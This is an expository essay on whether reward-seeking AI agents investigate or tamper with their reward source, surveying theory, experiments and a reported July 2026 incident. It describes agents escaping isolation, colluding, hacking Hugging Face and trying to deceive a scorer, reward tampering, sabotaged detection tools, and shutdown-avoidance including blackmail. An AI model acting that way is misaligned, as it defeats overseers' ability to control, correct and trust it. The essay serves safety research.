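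An imitator tries to do what a person would do in the same situation. It doesn't choose actions for the reward they bring, so the argument about testing the source of reward doesn't apply to it. Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation and avoid riskier designs, including his own. He reasons that no human has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator that tried to would be making an obvious error. Others have argued that an advanced predictor might deliberately make errors at critical moments to gain power, but Cohen isn't convinced. He worries more that developers won't be satisfied with systems that perform only as well as people.

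Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, lies between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser samples from the best fraction $q$ of what a person might do, rather than taking the single best action. If $q$ is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so the chance of a disastrous act rises from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. Cohen thinks even a $q$ of one in a trillion might be safe if the model of the person were exact. But this design may limit how capable an agent can become.

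A quantiliser may also become unsafe when its model of the person is inexact. Any good predictor assigns some probability to actions it can't rule out. If it assigns one in a million to a plan that no person would ever follow, and that plan has the highest predicted reward, a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser will follow it every time, just as a maximiser would.

In an assistance game, a machine and a person share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine infers it from the person's actions through inverse reinforcement learning. Cohen worries that the camera problem returns here in another form. The machine sees only a record of the person's actions, which it receives through some device. It could hypothesize that the person acted to make the world better, or that the person acted so that human-like actions would appear in the record. A machine that believed the second hypothesis would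 take over the device and keep entering such actions.

Cohen concedes that a machine might find this hypothesis less plausible than its counterpart for reward. That seems right, since most of what people do makes little sense as an attempt to be recorded. So an assistance game may weaken the incentive, but only if the machine's prior gives enough weight to ordinary human behaviour.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

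Developers use a similar compromise with language models. They train a base model to predict human text, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, penalising it for moving away from the original. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as standard for the leading language models of the time. They argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator and the agent is highly capable.

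The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average logarithm of how much more probable the agent's choices are under its own policy than under the base policy. If the agent always does something that the base policy would do with probability one in 22,000, the penalty is about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is infinite if the agent does something the base policy would never do.

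Staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, an imitator assigns a 1 per cent probability to pressing it, and the agent presses it 1 per cent of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0 and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large enough to permit almost any reward-maximising behaviour. They take any model of the person and add an instruction that switches it to a near-optimal policy for reward after some unprecedented event. Until the event happens, the altered model predicts exactly what the original does, so the imitator's data can't shift weight from the altered model to the original. If the instruction adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the altered model keeps at least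 $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

An agent that waits for the event and then follows the near-optimal policy therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about $\Delta$ bits over the rest of its life. $\Delta$ is the length of a description of the agent's goal, the event, and a number used in searching for the policy, plus a constant. It doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved or directly on how many examples the imitator saw. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly.

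The theorem about pessimism uses almost the same construction, except that it imagines the world changing after an unprecedented event, rather than the person. The imagined change deters the pessimistic agent, because it plans for the worst, but permits the imitator to act, because it averages over what the person might do.

How much this matters depends on the size of $\Delta$. If it were 20 bits, a budget of 14 nats would be enough. A program that includes a search and Bayes' rule is probably much longer than 20 bits, so a strict lifetime budget might still restrain the agent. But a small penalty allowance for each token, the unit of text a language model produces, adds up. At 0.1 nats per token, the allowance would reach 1,000 nats after 10,000 tokens.

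### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

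The agents learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so silence on both sides produced a steady reward. An agent used most of its budget early to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

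In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, because behaviour can change permanently even when the average divergence per token is low. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

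Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept responding with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real people than from the model of them. But they didn't check the data. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward.

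The result supports the claim that a reinforcement learner can adopt simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, tampering with its reward or seeking power. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem. They also didn't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal, which is a step in their argument.

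### An imitator that asks when unsure

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the person answering and 0.1 to silence, while another assigns probability 1 to answering. An imitator that weights the models equally gives silence a probability of 0.05. The pessimistic imitator gives 0.9 to answering and 0 to silence, and uses the remaining 0.1 to ask for help.

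If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the person would. Any limit on an agent's KL divergence from this imitator therefore also limits its KL divergence from the person. If the true model is among the imitator's hypotheses to begin with, designers can make the probability that it remains in the set as high as they wish. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

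The agent has to stop and ask when the plausible models disagree too much, although Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved earlier that the probability of asking goes to 0. The guarantee also limits how far the agent can surpass people, and it excludes only what the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues could not test the design because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the models might all leave out the same possibility.

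## Whether trained AI systems behave like these models

Theorems about AIXI and the pessimistic agents apply to real systems only if training produces something similar. A trained system may resemble these agents in some respects and not in others, and evidence of one similarity is not evidence of the rest. It might take its own future learning into account when it plans, as a Bayes-optimal agent does. It might investigate how people score it, as Cohen expects of advanced agents, or keep its options open when it is uncertain about the environment's dynamics.

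### Networks that learn to gamble

There is a theoretical reason to expect some kinds of training to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour. If designers draw a new task from some distribution for every training episode, and train a network with memory to earn as much reward as possible on average, they are maximising expected return in a BAMDP whose prior is that distribution. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn.

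*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested whether networks get close to this optimum on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, all simple enough to calculate the best strategy exactly. In each episode of a gambling task, the network had 20 pulls on two levers, whose payouts changed between episodes. The best strategy scores each lever by its Gittins index, which combines the lever's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. For example, suppose one lever has paid out on two of four pulls and the other is untried. An agent that began by considering every payout rate equally likely expects both to pay half the time. If it has pulls left after this one, the Bayes-optimal choice is the untried lever, because the agent has more to learn about it.

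The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal strategy. Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent. When each lever either pays out or doesn't, an optimal player needs to remember only the wins and losses on each lever. The researchers trained another network to translate these records into states of the trained network's memory, and the translated states produced nearly the right choices. The translation also worked in the other direction. Untrained networks did not resemble the optimal player in this way.

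This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce planning through learning, but only for small tasks drawn from the distribution the network trained on. No lever destroyed the agent or locked it out of the others, so the networks never had to weigh learning against survival. Meta-learning can also produce agents that do more than average over their uncertainty. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 paper on meta-learning, describes modified training procedures that made agents sensitive to risk and to their own uncertainty in simple decision problems. Designers may therefore be able to train agents to have some of the caution that Cohen and Hutter built into their idealised agent.

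### Language models with levers to pull

Language models get most of their knowledge from human text, which may not teach them to explore well. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with standard algorithms such as Thompson sampling in a choice between two levers. GPT-4 did about as well as the algorithms when the levers' chances of giving a reward differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2. The smaller gap is much harder to detect. Ranking the levers correctly 95 per cent of the time takes about 7 pulls of each if they give rewards 70 and 30 per cent of the time, but more than 30 pulls of each if they do so 60 and 40 per cent of the time.

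*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models got better at such games after either supervised training or reinforcement learning on them, and that their skills carried over to games six times as long. Skills learned through reinforcement learning transferred more reliably to levers with other kinds of payout. But the models improved mainly by making more sophisticated use of what they had found.

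A preference for exploiting can be Bayes-optimal. With few pulls left, a Bayes-optimal agent explores less than Thompson sampling does, and earns more reward by doing so. To find out whether a language model explores too little, researchers need to compare it with the optimum for its situation, as Mikulik and colleagues did, because the standard algorithms may explore too much.

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that giving actions informative names made language models explore less. The models did better if the names matched the rewards and much worse if they didn't. A Bayesian with a confident prior would behave similarly. The names didn't change what the actions did, so an observer who knew the model's goal and the true payouts could still have mispredicted its choice. This is a small, real example of the dependence on prior beliefs that makes AIXI's behaviour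 hard to predict.

### Exploring an unfamiliar place

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in text-based worlds that, unlike a set of levers, have layouts to map and tools to discover. There were three worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The agents had no task except to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. Ye and colleagues measured how much each agent covered of a prepared list of the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover. They then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how the notes changed its success at tasks in those worlds.

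| Explorer | Share of the list covered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 explored so much better than the small models that the results don't support a general claim that language models can't explore. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped early, and training them to complete tasks made their exploration worse. In the household, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 37 steps before this training and 12 after it.

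The negative numbers depart more clearly from the theory. A Bayes-optimal agent never expects free information to make it do worse. Qwen3-4B used none of its task steps to get the notes, yet it did worse with poor notes than with none. An agent that can't tell useful information from clutter has a reason not to look for information, and BAMDPs don't account for that reason.

Training on rewards taught Mikulik's networks to explore and Ye's agents to stop. The difference is probably that the gambling networks faced new payouts in every episode, so they had to learn the payouts each time. An agent that trains repeatedly on similar households can learn where things usually are and go straight to them. If it meets only households of that kind, it has little left to learn, and even a Bayes-optimal agent would hardly explore. But the trained agent would then do badly in a household with different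 rules. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what the agent had to do before it could use them, and added distractions, the success of the agent they had trained only on tasks fell substantially.

Directly rewarding exploration reduced the problem. Ye and colleagues mixed one exploration run into every five task runs and, in the exploration runs, rewarded the agent for covering more of the list. Qwen3-4B's average success in the ordinary worlds rose from 73.9 per cent with task training alone to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent if it could explore first. In failed runs, the agent trained with exploration recovered from about a fifth of its errors, while the agent with only task training recovered from none.

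All of this measures whether agents can explore when asked, not whether they would give up reward, time or safety to learn something. The evidence on the second question is less systematic.

### What the agents in the July 2026 incident wanted to know

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of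 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' work, in 97 of them, and an interest in finding solutions or the records of other attempts in 89. They judged that the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Many agents had only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

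These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, did the classifying. Wijk and colleagues had little time to check its work, and they say it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they did not examine how training had shaped the behaviour.

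Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct secret strings without using the specified flaws. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained strings, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings.

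No agent could easily correct this belief on its own, because the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its work, and submitting ended the agent's run. With the message board, one agent's submission could inform the others. Some agents arranged to send the group information about the scorer after their own run had ended, even though a malfunction could make them fail.

The agent that first proposed these experiments later considered a riskier one of its own. It dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent. Cohen argues that an advanced agent would weigh a test's downsides against its value in this way. But this is one piece of written reasoning from an enormous record, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the causes of its behaviour.

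### Learning the source of reward, or pursuing a task too far

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a different account. It describes the agents as looking for solutions online to pass the evaluation, and attributes the incident to reward hacking (earning reward in an unintended way), persistence, and the influence of messages from other agents. On this account, the agents were persisting at a task they could not do properly, rather than learning what reward is.

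The pattern of participation fits both accounts. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The earlier calculation about testing the source of reward predicts something like this. If honest work brings no reward, the agent has none to lose, so even a high risk of shutdown shouldn't deter it from a test that might bring some. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with a task it can't solve has more time to come across the board.

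Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident, the model probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. Such a habit could grow in the way Turner describes, even in an agent with no concept of reward.

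Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Earlier reports had made the agents seem less culpable. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were just completing a task and may not have thought of it as cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he had studied was mapping out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously.

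"Pursuing the task too far" is therefore not quite right either. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. An agent that cared about the task as stated, and had concluded that it was impossible, had nothing left to pursue. These agents tried to make a failure look like a success, which makes sense only if they were after the score. Even OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

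But the agents did not behave like Cohen's, which secures its own reward for as long as it can. Many gave information away with no benefit to their own score, and some sacrificed their runs for the group. They often reasoned about deceiving automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, even though only people could stop them. The investigators found no plan to keep control of a reward signal beyond the evaluation. The agents are probably best described as seeking a passing grade in one test and using knowledge of the scorer to get it. This supports the part of Cohen's argument in which an agent investigates what produces its reward, but gives little support to the part in which the agent takes over the world to protect that source.

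The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. When it later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments, unlike incidents, can show what an agent would have done with different beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the program grading its code rewarded one style of writing loops, while OpenAI's leadership preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks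 and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy used that style in 70 per cent of cases and the second in 20 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A system that followed its developers instead would have a negative gap. A simpler experiment couldn't distinguish a wish to please the grader from a general impression that one style was better. In this design, the proximal and distal models of reward predict different behaviour, so the results show which model the system's behaviour fits.

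Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version's honesty in this test depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

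The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is stronger evidence about motivation than the incident, but its scope is narrower. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the model didn't have to investigate anything. A large gap also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. The dispute between Cohen and his critics over whether a capable agent would still want a forged score remains open.

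Denison and colleagues (2024) studied tampering directly by training language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. Anthropic presents this work as a controlled demonstration of what could happen in principle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models tampered in fewer than 1 per cent of trials and that the sequence of environments was artificial. Further training reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. A planner like AIXI would tamper nearly every time it understood that tampering would increase its reward, so these models were either usually unaware of the opportunity or not maximising reward.

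The same review describes the evidence from a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues as only "weakly plausible", partly because of doubts about the prompts. In that study, reasoning models exploited loopholes in their instructions. Later work by Anthropic suggests that learning such exploits can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, published by The Decoder, reports that a model that had learned to exploit its training tasks wrote a weakened tool when researchers asked it to help detect misalignment. Training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming.

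### Shutdown in a situation the agent hasn't met

The power-seeking theorems cover all possible goals, but training rules out most of them because a trained agent's goal has to fit the rewards it received. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether trained agents still tend to seek power under this restriction. They assume the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation.

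Their proof uses retargetability, which means that changing a setting redirects a decision procedure. Training fixed the rewards of familiar states, but the shutdown state and the states beyond it are new, so swapping their rewards doesn't conflict with the training data. If a goal makes the agent shut down, the reward of the shutdown state can be swapped with that of another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. A patient enough agent then avoids shutdown, because it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that fits the training equally well and favours staying on.

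For example, let the discount rate be 0.9. Shutdown gives a reward of $x$ once, immediately. The alternative is a path to a place that gives $y$ at every step, starting three steps from now. The path is worth

$$y\times\frac{0.9^3}{1-0.9}=7.29\,y.$$

If $x=1$ and $y=0.1$, the agent shuts down, because shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth 0.729. If the values of $x$ and $y$ are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.1 and staying on is worth 7.29, so the agent stays on. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent stays on under about 93 per cent of goals.

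That figure is high largely because shutdown gives a reward only once. If shutdown gave a reward of $x$ at every step, as in the example from Turner and colleagues, it would be worth $10x$, and only 36 per cent of goals would favour staying on. That percentage would be higher if the agent had more places to go. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution, as is Tarsney's warning that results that depend on substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support for instrumental convergence in Bostrom's broad sense.

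Krakovna and Kramar's setting is also where the agent's knowledge should matter most, because the situation is new to it. The proof needs a place the agent can reach, but a real agent also has to believe that it can get there. Suppose the agent gives probability $q$ to the path being open and expects no reward if it is blocked. The table shows how many goals then favour trying the path over immediate shutdown. In the last column, an agent that finds the path blocked after three steps can go back and shut down three steps later. All the figures are new calculations.

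| Probability that the path is open | Goals favouring the path if there is no way back | Goals favouring the path if the agent can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 64% |

Uncertainty weakens the tendency in both columns. When the agent thinks the path is probably blocked, the tendency holds for a majority of goals if the agent can turn back, but only a minority if it can't. A trained agent should show this pattern if its plans account for what it will learn along the way, but not if it acts out of habit or reacts to the word "shutdown".

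### An experiment on options and unknown dynamics

There is evidence that some models resist shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes test scenarios from the year before in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. But resistance alone doesn't show what role uncertainty plays. To find out, researchers would have to vary how sure a model is about the consequences of its actions and see whether its choice changes.

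The July incident offers a few hints. Agents that wanted to try a dangerous experiment looked for volunteers with little of their working budget left, who had less future to lose. One volunteer fell silent after an experiment that could have crashed its run, and within minutes others were warning the group not to repeat it. They learned from another agent's destruction, since an agent can't observe its own. Another agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for the group. It gave in after concluding that its chance of success might already be close to zero. These choices are roughly what one would expect from agents that weigh the value of their remaining options. However, the agents were also under pressure from others, some had been trained to collaborate, and nobody varied the conditions systematically.

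None of the studies described above changed an agent's certainty about its environment's dynamics and then measured whether it kept its options open or avoided shutdown. Ye and colleagues changed the dynamics but measured task success, while Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about the grader rather than the dynamics. Combining their methods would come close to the experiment we need.

Researchers could build a text world with the choice from the last table, between an exit that ends the run and a path that may be blocked. They would train one copy of a model on documents implying that such paths are usually open, and another on documents implying that they are usually blocked. The true dynamics would be the same for both. Each copy would face the choice with many goals, including plenty for which ending the run is best. In half the trials, the copy could turn back if it found the path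 blocked. The copies would also need to bet on whether the path was open, so that the researchers could check that the documents had changed the copies' expectations.

The exit and the path should have neutral names, because Austin and colleagues found that names alone can change how much a model explores. Some trials should include a sealed room whose contents affect none of the agent's goals. An agent that accepts a penalty to look inside either values knowledge for its own sake or can't tell useful knowledge from useless. Other trials should let the agent inspect its scorer for a small penalty, to test whether uncertainty about the world leads it to investigate the path or the source of its reward.

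If agents behaved as the table predicts, about 50 goals in each condition would usually be enough to detect the main effect, the difference between 36 and 64 per cent at a probability of 0.1. Detecting the predicted difference between 86 and 90 per cent at a probability of 0.5 would take more than 1,000 goals in each condition.
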